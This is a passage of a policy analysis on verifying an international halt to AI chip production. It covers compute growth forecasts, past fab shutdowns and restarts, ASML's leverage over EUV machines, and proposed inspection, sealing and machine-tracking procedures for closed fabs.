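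That seems right as long as tracking works. If it fails, each year's production adds to the number of chips that nobody can find, whereas a halt would prevent any new chips from going missing. The case for a halt is therefore stronger the less governments trust their tracking, and they should not trust it very much at present.

Neither approach finds chips that are already hidden. Analysts usually measure data centers by their equivalent in H100s, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data center equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, but they could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 whose owner was trying to hide it.

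### What a halt achieves when millions of chips remain

Closing Russia's last three production reactors hardly changed how many weapons the country could build, because its plutonium stockpile was already so large. Halting chip production would have a much larger effect, because the stock of AI chips is growing so quickly.

Forecasts of total computing power give a rough idea of how much each year's production adds. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Leaving aside chips that owners retire, the amount added in a year, as a share of the stock at the start of that year, would be:

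- Russian plutonium, at up to 1.2 tons a year and a stockpile of about 128 tons: 1.2 ÷ 128 ≈ 0.9 percent
- AI computing power, growing tenfold in two years: √10 − 1 ≈ 220 percent
- AI computing power, growing a hundredfold in five years: 100^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 150 percent

Relative to the existing stock, a year of chip production is therefore at least 150 times as large as a year of plutonium production was. The chip figures are forecasts, but counts of actual chips also suggest rapid growth. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in late 2024, and Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 figure is 20.2 million. The two counts may not cover the same chips, but they suggest at least fivefold growth in under two years.

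Two years into a halt, the world would have a tenth to a sixth of the computing power it would have had if growth had continued at the forecast rates. After that the stock would start to shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip works for a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands. The decline would probably start slowly, because at these growth rates 60 to 70 percent of the computing power comes from chips less than a year old. Owners who could not buy replacements would also have good reason to keep old chips running.

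But existing chips could already support many large training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ in three months. If the average existing accelerator is about as powerful as an H100, the world has enough for roughly 1,500 such runs at once.

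A cluster of 13,000 H100s is also only slightly larger than the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes stopping AI chip production as "simple". It also argues that governments could find every relevant data center as long as training a cutting-edge model took more than 100,000 chips, but Kaplan's figure suggests that it can take far fewer.

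A production halt would therefore keep developers from building models much larger than today's, but not from building more models like today's best. This is why the draft treaty also covers existing chips. Governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared data center within 120 days.

### Progress without new chips

The strongest objection to relying on a production halt is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, because better designs and training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Kaplan wrote that this algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities.

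Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given result fall by two thirds each year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a model takes 13,000 H100s three months to train today, then in five years an equally capable one could be trained in the same time on about 50 H100s at the slower rate, or fewer than two at the faster rate. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at either rate for five years, but if it does, inspectors will need to worry about smaller and smaller groups of chips.

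These estimates also give a rough idea of how much a halt would slow AI down. If computing power grows 2.5 to 3.2 times a year and efficiency grows three to six times, new chips account for between a third and a half of the combined growth (measured on a logarithmic scale), and a halt would remove only that share.

One reply is that a halt would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which require chips. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is hard to say how much progress would slow, and companies could make up for some of the shortage by moving chips from serving customers to research.

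Barnett and colleagues also replied that limits on research would help but might not be necessary, because a production halt alone might delay dangerous AI by decades. This looks too optimistic. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would make up for a hundredfold loss of computing power in a little over four years, and if they improved sixfold, in less than three. The draft treaty, published later the same year, treats limits on research as necessary.

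Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that moves AI toward superintelligence, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that making such research illegal would deter almost all scientists. It also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily gave up certain genetic experiments.

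A research ban might well work for a while, but it would be far more intrusive than closing factories. It is also getting harder to enforce by monitoring people, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Those systems run on chips, so inspectors would again have to know what was happening inside data centers, which the moratorium was supposed to make unnecessary.

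### Whether governments would agree

All of these plans depend on a political decision that governments have not made. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide determination to act, similar to that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

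A design on paper can still help test whether the rules fit together. For example, it can show that a cap on chips would not last long if members could freely sell chipmaking equipment to outsiders. It cannot show that Taiwan, China or TSMC would accept the rules, and even a signed agreement may not take effect, as happened with the 1994 reactor agreement.

The proposals also come from a small group of people. Scher helped write three of the papers discussed here, and Koopmanschap and Baker helped write two each. So when these papers agree that closing fabs or tracking chips is feasible, that is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams.

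The main government initiatives of late 2026 did not go nearly as far, and would not limit how many chips a fab could make. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposed an international compact on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A new American rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

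Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty. The nuclear record supports this, since Baker found that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. But if computing power grows as forecast, each year of preparation would multiply the world's supply by two and a half to three before production stopped.

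## Evidence from chip fabs that stopped or were cut off from suppliers

Storms and earthquakes have stopped several fabs, and in 2018 American export controls crippled a new one in China. These cases suggest an experienced crew can restart a fab within days or weeks if suppliers keep helping.

The owners whose fabs lost power or were hit by earthquakes wanted to restart as quickly as possible, and the Chinese owner wanted help that the US government had forbidden. A government that wanted inspectors to believe its fabs were closed while it prepared to resume production could stockpile parts and rehearse the restart, so it might restart faster than these companies did.

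### Storms and earthquakes

In February 2021 a winter storm caused power outages across Texas. *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* (King, 2021) reported that Samsung and NXP, which makes chips for cars, had stopped production in Austin. Samsung's plant mainly made 14- and 11-nanometer chips, a few generations behind the most advanced chips then. According to Evertiq, the research firm TrendForce expected the plant to take at least a week to return to full production.

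Samsung's Texas plant took more than a month to recover, even though the local utility had warned of the outage. A Samsung executive told investors that the plant had recovered earlier than the company expected, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*.

NXP published an account of its own restart that explains why the work is so slow. The company lost electricity at its two Austin fabs on February 15, and then most of its gas and water. About 20 people stayed at each fab around the clock to keep the tanks of chemicals and gases safe. After the utilities returned in late February, crews had to:

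1. restore the safety systems, heating and cooling, and test the air for gases, which took several days
2. power up and test just under 1,000 machines in each fab, which took many more days
3. measure the stray particles in each machine before certifying it for production
4. check the unfinished wafers and gradually increase output.

Much of the damage came from the cold. The machines need a temperature steady to within about one degree, and the storm left the buildings far below that range. Copper pipes burst in the 1,000-pound air-handling units, and NXP had to cut through the roof and use a crane to replace the units. In mid-March, NXP was still checking that the plants were safe.

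Earthquakes have caused much shorter stops. After one hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had over 70 percent of its machines working within 10 hours and all of them within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). TSMC told Fortune (2024) that the earthquake had damaged a few machines but no EUV machines.

In July 2026 another earthquake stopped TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan. A day later the utilities were working normally and engineers were recalibrating the equipment, according to Chen's *TSMC* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported a full recovery within a week.

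The table adds the reported losses. Samsung's come from Data Center Dynamics, and those for the January 2025 earthquake come from TSMC (2025).

| Stoppage | Cause | Time to recover | Reported loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | Loss of power and water | More than a month | $270–360 million, with 71,000 wafers affected |
| NXP, Austin, 2021 | Loss of power, gas and water | More than four weeks | Not given |
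| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | Three days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake and aftershocks | Not given | NT$5.3 billion (about $163 million) |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, July 2026 | Magnitude 7 earthquake | One week | Not given |

The main difference between Austin and Taiwan was probably the utilities. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs kept their power in April 2024, so crews could start checking machines at once. In Austin, crews first had to make the buildings usable.

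The financial losses were small for companies of this size. TSMC's loss in January 2025 was well under 1 percent of its revenue for the quarter. A loss of that size would be negligible to a government that had decided to break an agreement.

### How soon an idle fab could produce chips

NXP normally needs two weeks to restart a fab after planned maintenance. This is a better guide than its recovery from the storm to how long a fab closed under a treaty would take to restart. Before planned maintenance, NXP spends about a week carefully shutting the fab down, and an owner closing a fab under a treaty would have time to do the same.

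After a restart, an advanced wafer would still need roughly three months of processing, so the first finished wafers would appear about three and a half months after the decision to resume. Packaging them with memory would add more time.

This estimate assumes the production line starts empty. When NXP idles a fab, it protects the unfinished wafers so it can complete them afterward. A government could do the same with accelerator wafers and have finished chips soon after the machines were ready. Clearing the line before closure would prevent this.

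The estimate also implies a smaller difference between closing a fab and converting it. A converted fab's machines would already be running, but its operators would still need about three months to process the first accelerator wafers. Carefully idling the fab instead would add only about two weeks to that time. The difference could be larger, because NXP's figure comes from fabs that make less advanced chips, and staff could find other jobs during a long closure.

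These cases don't show whether a fab would restart as easily after five years. The longest stop was at Samsung, which announced on March 30, about six weeks after the storm, that manufacturing had resumed, according to a UC Davis page. But the worst damage at NXP came from losing heat and power, not from standing idle, so an owner who kept the building warm, clean and lightly staffed could probably preserve most of the equipment for much longer than six weeks.

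Such a fab would normally become outdated while idle, but it would lose less of its value under an agreement that also stopped other countries from developing better chips.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a Chinese startup that had built a plant worth about $6 billion to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. In the fall of 2018 the US Justice Department accused it of stealing American technology, and the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it. (A US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.)

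Less than a month later, Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reported that the American suppliers' consultants had left and the factories were silent. Jinhua had been within months of full-scale production of about 60,000 wafers a month. European suppliers left too, according to AJOT, and work on expanding the plant stopped.

Jinhua seems to have kept some production going for a while after the US ban. In early 2019, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that the company had almost run out of imported materials and would stop production within weeks. The ban therefore took four or five months to end what production there was, without anyone damaging a machine or entering the plant.

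The Jinhua case is strong evidence that suppliers can stop a new fab, but weaker evidence that they can stop an established one. Jinhua was still installing its equipment and learning to use it, and it relied on United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese company, for help with the technology. TSMC has decades of experience and could keep larger stocks.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis of China's chip industry by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), estimated that if the United States stopped sales and service of all equipment with any American content to restricted Chinese companies, existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". This is close to what happened at Jinhua, but the analysis argues for tighter controls and does not show how it calculated the figure.

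Partial bans have had much less effect. The US bars its citizens and residents from servicing restricted equipment in China, yet SMIC, the country's leading maker of advanced processors, has produced tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. A cutoff is likely to close a fab only if nearly every important supplier takes part.

### Letting fabs run without improving them

The United States has also tried to freeze the technology of working fabs. In 2023 it allowed a few foreign chipmakers to send most American equipment to their Chinese plants without a license, but it ended that privilege on August 29, 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the companies had 120 days to get licenses. The bureau intended to license what they needed to run their existing fabs, but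 nothing that would expand capacity or upgrade technology.

The decision affected Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, although Intel had already sold its Chinese fab to SK Hynix (SiliconANGLE, *US makes it harder for chipmakers to run fabs in China*, 2025). Washington soon withdrew the privilege from TSMC's Nanjing plant too (Fortune, 2025).

The companies kept their supplies. In December, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for chipmaking tool shipments to China in 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC also received one for Nanjing (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*).

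Preventing upgrades has been harder. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that by August 2026 both companies were spending more on equipment for their Chinese plants and upgrading existing lines. (NAND is memory that keeps its data when the power is off.) This doesn't prove that either company broke the rules, since they may have bought the equipment earlier or from suppliers outside the United States, or their licenses may allow more than Washington announced. Maintenance is also hard to separate from improvement, because a company that replaces a worn-out machine with a current model has done both.

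SK Hynix then asked for permission to expand. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that the company wanted American equipment to fill empty cleanroom space in Dalian, China. It argued that the extra income would help pay for two new plants in New York, where its subsidiary planned to invest about $45 billion. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, opposed the expansion, but the Commerce Department had not formally refused it. The two sides were still negotiating the 2027 license for maintaining the existing plant.

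Within 15 months, a rule meant to protect national security had become part of a negotiation over American investment. People familiar with the talks said that SK Hynix needed more advanced production in China to stay competitive. That pressure will probably grow, because a fab that cannot improve falls further behind its rivals every year.

The licenses have a practical advantage over inspection because they limit how much equipment suppliers can ship, and they expire every year, so the owner has to keep asking for permission. However, they control only what goes into a fab, and an official who approves a shipment of parts cannot tell from it which chips the fab is making.

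At least one fab has moved to older products because of American limits. SK Hynix increased the share of 21-nanometer lines making older types of memory at its plant in Wuxi, according to I-Connect007's *SK Hynix to Expand Wuxi Fab Legacy Production Capacity*. This shows that a company can keep a restricted fab in business with less advanced chips. But SK Hynix was adapting to a shortage of equipment, and the same lines could presumably return to newer products if the equipment became available.

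### How far EUV machines depend on ASML

An EUV machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million, and its owner still depends on ASML after buying it. People familiar with EUV machines told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the machines need frequent maintenance and quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral republished, does not give a more precise timeframe. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves. With enough spare parts, they could probably keep the machines running for some time.

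The same report said that ASML could shut the machines down remotely. American officials had asked what would happen to the machines if China invaded Taiwan, and ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable them. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, later said that any machine connected to the internet could be stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). His remark was about networked machines in general and does not confirm that ASML has a working shutoff.

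If the shutoff exists, it would be most useful against an invader who captured the machines by surprise. A government planning to break an agreement could disconnect the machines first. ASML would then have to rely on withholding parts and service, unless the machines were designed to stop when they lost contact with the company.

ASML would also need permission or orders from governments to do that, and governments disagree. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML machines already in China, which are deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill would affect more than 300 machines and put up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty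 and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Critics of the bill warn that cutting off service might lead Chinese companies to take the machines apart, modify them and copy them, according to IO+.

A country could still make AI chips if all its EUV machines were removed. Chinese engineers make Huawei's Ascend accelerators with DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. This costs more and yields fewer working chips, but an agreement covering only fabs with EUV machines would not prevent it.

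### Moving and copying machines

Chipmakers can move machines between fabs. Under American rules, a Chinese fab that says it makes only older chips can import equipment that a fab making advanced chips cannot. Patel and colleagues write that a buyer can have such equipment delivered to a warehouse and later install it in any fab. They also describe two SMIC buildings connected by a bridge with an automated overhead track for wafers. The United States restricts one building but lets the other import equipment for older chips. Because wafers can pass between them, the two buildings can work as a single fab without moving machines.

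This evidence shows that counting buildings is a poor way to measure capacity. An agreement would have to track individual machines even after their fab had closed. The evidence doesn't show that someone could secretly move an EUV machine. Specialists would have to take the machine apart, ship it, reassemble it and realign its mirrors, and the new site would need a cleanroom.

Discarded machines can also be valuable for their parts. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that China had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built it using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, according to Daily Sabah. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. TrendForce (2025) reported that the government was aiming for working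 chips by 2028, though people familiar with the project thought 2030 more realistic.

In July 2026 Reuters still described the prototype as years from production, but it also reported that China had started making its own immersion DUV machines, the type it uses for its most advanced chips. ASML may therefore lose its leverage over the DUV fabs well before it loses its leverage over EUV fabs.

The prototype is a good reason to destroy the key parts of a closed fab's machines instead of selling them. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often run a domestic machine next to a Western one and use the Western machine's readings to improve their own. A sold machine could therefore help someone build its replacement, even if it never made another accelerator.

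### What a running fab uses

A working fab needs electricity, water, natural gas and nitrogen around the clock. According to NXP, an interruption of a fraction of a second can pause the systems and force the crew to recheck equipment and wafers. Operators therefore have a strong reason to run continuously, so a fab's electricity use should be much steadier than that of a factory that closes at night. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to release outdoors.

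An idle fab still uses some electricity if its owner wants to be able to restart it, because someone has to keep the chemicals safe and the air warm and clean. Low power use would therefore be good evidence that a fab wasn't producing at full capacity, but weaker evidence that the owner had given up on restarting or that nobody was running a few machines inside.

NXP does not say how much electricity its fabs used before, during or after the shutdown. Without such measurements, the difference in electricity use between a preserved fab and a slowly running one is unknown. Barnett and colleagues' proposal to check a production halt with satellite images and electricity monitoring depends on that difference being large enough to detect.

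A fab's use of other supplies is easier to hide. NXP switched to diesel when its gas supply fell almost to zero, and it can make its own nitrogen or use stored liquid nitrogen. An owner hiding production could do the same, so a low gas reading or a lack of nitrogen deliveries would not prove that a fab had stopped.

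## What verified closure of a leading-edge fab would require

Nobody has published a complete procedure for closing a fab under inspection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the details to an international technical body, but other publications describe parts of what a procedure could include. Baker worked out a hypothetical scheme for tracking AI chips and the machines that make them, and much of it would also work at a closed fab. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, discuss inspections of chip factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a proposal for locking chipmaking machines electronically.

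The table lists these steps in order. Steps marked "Inference" follow from how fabs and reactors work, but are not based on a published plan.

| Step at the fab | Counterpart at the reactors | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The government declares the plant and its machines | An agreed list of reactors | Baker |
| 2. Inspectors check the declaration | Longer visits in the first year, with photographs | Baker; Wasil and colleagues |
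| 3. The owner starts the last wafer | The last load of fuel | Inference |
| 4. The owner finishes or destroys the wafers in process | Removal of the used fuel | Inference |
| 5. Inspectors seal the EUV machines, or crews remove them | Seals on valves, removal of pumps | Inference, except for electronic locks |
| 6. Meters record the use of electricity and other utilities | Satellite images of vapor and warm water | Barnett and colleagues; Baker |
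| 7. Inspectors return | Annual visits | Wasil and colleagues; the interval is an inference |
| 8. Inspectors track any machines that leave | None | Baker; Scher and colleagues |

The last row has no counterpart in the reactor shutdowns because nobody can move a reactor, while a fab's owner can sell or move nearly everything important inside it.

### Declaring and checking the plant

Under Baker's scheme, governments would give an international organization the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each of their chip-making machines. NXP's older fabs in Austin have just under 1,000 machines each, so the list for a leading-edge fab would be long but manageable.

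Inspectors could then check whether the list was plausible. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most it could produce. For EUV machines, a simple version would be:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ EUV layers per wafer

Suppose a fab has 10 EUV machines, each makes 50,000 exposures a month, and each wafer needs 25 EUV layers. The fab can then process 20,000 wafers a month. These are round numbers for illustration, and an owner could exceed that total by replacing some EUV layers with repeated exposures on older machines. But if ASML's sales records showed 12 machines and inspectors found 10, they would know to look for the other two.

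On the first visit, inspectors would compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and search for undeclared machines. They should also measure the fab's electricity use while it is still running: in full production, idle but warm, and with only a few machines working. Without those figures they would struggle to interpret later meter readings.

### The last wafers

The agreement would set a date for the last wafer start, but production would continue after that. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one would still have about 60,000 unfinished wafers in the line.

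The number of accelerators they could become depends on the size of the dies, as chips are called before packaging. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. Dividing the area of a 300-millimeter wafer by that gives 82 dies, but rectangles fit badly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the loss at the edge, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die:

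πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 82 − 23 ≈ 60 dies

If 60 percent of the dies work, each wafer yields 36 good ones, and the 60,000 unfinished wafers would yield about 2.2 million. An H100 contains one die of nearly this size, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators contain two. At one die per accelerator, 2.2 million dies would be enough to increase the world's existing stock of accelerators by more than a tenth.

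Negotiators would have to decide whether the owner could finish the wafers still in production when the fab closed. If a finished wafer sold for $20,000, destroying all 60,000 would cost the owner $1.2 billion. Destroying only the accelerator wafers would be cheaper and would probably be the best compromise. The agreement should also limit wafer starts between signature and closure, because owners would have a reason to fill the line while it was still legal.

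Storing unfinished wafers at the fab would be a mistake. North Korea's first reactor freeze left about 8,000 used fuel rods at Yongbyon, and unfinished wafers would give a fab's owner a similar head start if it resumed production. Inspectors would also need to account for finished dies not yet packaged with memory.

### Sealing, removing parts or dismantling

An inspector could put tamper-evident seals on each EUV machine's power supply and on the opening where wafers enter. An electronic lock would make the seals harder to defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes machines that would need authorization from an international body's representative before making a different chip design. That proposal is for a factory making security chips, but a closed fab could use a simpler version that blocked every design. An owner with enough time and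 skilled engineers might still get around the lock.

Crews could also remove parts that the owner can't replace, such as an EUV machine's mirrors, which nobody outside ASML's supply chain can make. North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon but later used a pumping station instead, so the choice of part matters a great deal. The removed parts would have to go to another country, since a government willing to break a seal would also be willing to break into a local warehouse.

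Dismantling a fab means removing its machines. Reinstalling them could take four or five months, judging by Samsung's schedule for equipping its plant in Taylor, Texas.

The restart times below include three months to process the first wafers, but not packaging. They assume that skilled staff are still available.

| Method | Time to first finished wafers | Main costs | What the owner loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
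| Sealing | About 3½ months | Inspections, and keeping the building warm, clean and staffed | Sales, for as long as the closure lasts |
| Removing key parts | Somewhat longer than for sealing if the parts come back, years if they don't | The same, plus specialist work and storage abroad | Sales, and the ability to restart alone |
| Dismantling | About 7 to 8 months if the machines come back, years if not | Removal and shipping; over €200 million for each EUV machine that needs replacing | Sales and most of the plant's value, less whatever the machines fetch |

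Only the range for sealing has much evidence, and that evidence comes from NXP's less advanced fabs. Filling a stopped reactor with concrete cost about $73 million and destroyed almost nothing of value, whereas scrapping 10 EUV machines would destroy more than €2 billion worth of equipment.

Removing key parts therefore looks like the best choice for a closure that governments might later reverse, because it costs the owner far less than dismantling and a restart would need the cooperation of whoever held the parts. Sealing alone would be enough only if other governments could respond within about three months.

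### Meters, gates and neighboring fabs

Inspectors can identify plutonium through the wall of a can by its radiation, but neither a fab nor a finished chip gives off radiation that would reveal what the fab has been making. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the machines are drawing power and whether wafers are moving.

Baker suggests attaching instruments to chip-making machines or their power supplies to measure how much they produce. This would work especially well on EUV machines, whose lasers need a lot of power. A meter on each machine would be more informative than one for the whole building, because an idle fab that its owner was preserving would still use power for air conditioning.

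Baker also suggests permanent monitoring at fab gates. At the missile plants, inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Chips are much smaller, and one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which holds about 900 good dies. Inspectors would struggle to check everything of that size at a running fab, but very little should enter or leave a closed one.

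They also have to draw the site's boundary in the right place. Besides the two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge for wafers, Patel and colleagues found a startup building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted maker of advanced chips. The startup was free to import most Western equipment. If one of two neighboring fabs closed, its owner could move unfinished wafers or even machines next door. Neighboring fabs may also share power and cooling equipment, so satellite images and meters at the edge of the site could be hard to interpret.

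Monitoring covered each reactor individually, but for fabs it should cover the whole site, including any neighboring building that wafers can reach without passing an inspector. Crews could wall off a bridge between buildings, but inspectors would still have to monitor the neighboring fab if it kept making phone chips.

### How often inspectors would need to visit

Suppose the example fab has closed with an empty line, and its owner secretly restarts it the day after a visit. Machines take two weeks to restart and wafers take 90 days to process, so the first wafers are finished on day 104. The fab then produces:

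20,000 wafers × 60 dies × 60 percent = 720,000 good dies a month

That is enough for about 55 clusters of 13,000 accelerators, if the owner can get the memory and packaging. Each cluster could train a model like most of those Anthropic released in 2026. Even a tiny restart would matter, because a single wafer yields 36 good dies, more than twice the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. About 360 wafers, or roughly half a day's starts, would supply the dies for one 13,000-accelerator cluster.

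The next table shows how many good dies the owner could make before the next visit if nothing else revealed the restart.

| Time between visits | Line empty at closure | Unfinished wafers left in the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | None, with 74 days to spare | 380,000 |
| 3 months | None, with 13 days to spare | 1.8 million |
| 6 months | 1.9 million | 4 million |
| 1 year | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |

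These figures are too high if the fab restarts slowly or its yield falls, and too low if the owner has rehearsed and can restart in less than two weeks. Even so, monthly visits would reveal a restart long before any chips emerged, provided the line was empty at closure. Quarterly visits would reveal it only just before chips emerged, and annual visits could miss production equal to almost a third of the world's existing accelerators.

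A Siberian reactor made about 400 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is 33 kilograms a month, enough for about eight weapons. The 1997 White House fact sheet, reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy, gives a higher estimate, equivalent to 42 kilograms a month, or about 10 weapons. Yongbyon took about two months to restart after workers removed the seals. If a Siberian reactor took as long, inspectors who visited once a year could miss 10 months of operation and about 330 kilograms of plutonium. The operators would still have to let the fuel cool and reprocess it, so inspectors who visited every quarter would probably discover a restart before the operators had separated any plutonium.

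Annual visits were acceptable because Russia already had so much plutonium. A month of production at one reactor would have added about 0.03 percent to Russia's weapons stockpile. A month of production at the example fab would add 3.6 percent to the world's stock of accelerators, counting one die per accelerator.

Monthly visits would still need few inspectors. If four inspectors spent three days at each of 20 fabs every month, the total would be 2,880 person-days a year, or about 13 full-time jobs. That is over seven times the limit for all the stopped reactors combined, but it would take less than half the staff of one permanent post at a missile plant.

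Baker recommends short notice and random timing. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice for some inspections and as little as two hours under its stronger agreements. Two hours would be better for a fab with neighbors, since in a day the staff could probably move a small number of wafers next door. Completely random timing could leave long gaps between visits. If visits averaged one a month, there would be about a 3 percent chance of none in a given 104 days. Visiting on an unpredictable day each month would avoid this.

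Cameras and meters that sent data every day would reveal a restart much sooner than the visits alone. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, so the equipment for remote monitoring already exists. Even with a warning, governments might not stop a restart, just as nobody stopped North Korea's.

### Tracking the machines

Once a machine leaves a fab, Baker proposes that inspectors track it with cameras and satellite positioning devices, and protect the vehicles that carry it. If the owner chose to scrap it, inspectors and unattended cameras would monitor the destruction. Baker also suggests that chips could be stored until they became obsolete. Storage would work poorly for machines, because an agreement that slowed chipmaking everywhere would also keep old machines valuable.

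An EUV machine is shipped in pieces, so inspectors should tag its main modules as well as its frame, then visit the new site to confirm that every piece has arrived. Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting up a system to track EUV machines, other components and raw materials would take one to three years, so that work would need to start before the first closure.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has stricter rules for machines that make AI chips than for the chips themselves, because the machines can keep producing chips for many years. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked the chips. Selling a machine would require the agreement of every member of the governing council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the machine or leave the treaty.

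This is the right emphasis, and few other plans share it. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include export controls on fab equipment, and only three include fab inspections. By the earlier formula, one missing EUV machine could support 2,000 wafers a month, or 72,000 good dies, in a fab that had everything else required.

Most of the other machines are harder to control. The draft treaty covers equipment for steps such as etching, testing and packaging, and much of it can also make ordinary chips. Tracking all of it as closely as EUV machines would be expensive. It would make more sense to track EUV machines and the most advanced older lithography machines individually, and to check sales records for the rest.

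### What inspectors need to see

The reactors belonged to governments, and government agencies ran the monitoring. Because leading-edge fabs belong to companies, a government would need legal powers to stop production and let foreign inspectors in, and would probably have to compensate shareholders. Some fabs, such as Samsung's in Texas, are outside their owner's home country, so the government with the power to close a plant may not be the one that helped pay for it.

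The companies would also worry about industrial spying, because a rival's engineer could learn a lot from a leading-edge fab's machine settings, the order of its production steps, its defect records or its customers' designs. Baker warns that directly examining chip-making machines could raise stronger information-security concerns than examining the chips.

However, inspectors at a closed fab need to see much less than they would at a running one:

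- every room large enough to hold a production line
- the identity and position of each machine on the list
- the seals, the meters and any missing parts
- the storage areas, to confirm that they contain no unfinished wafers.

Inspectors could do all of this without seeing the recipe for a chip. Before the baseline inspection, the owner could cover screens and move customers' masks to a sealed vault. After production stopped, engineers could also erase the settings from the machines and keep a copy elsewhere, which would protect trade secrets and might slow a restart a little.

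Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a challenge inspection can protect secrets through a procedure called managed access. It can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they choose, but it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. At a fab, the owner might cover a machine's control panel but leave its power meter and wafer entrance in view. The inspectors' photographs could stay at the fab in a safe that opens only with both sides' keys.

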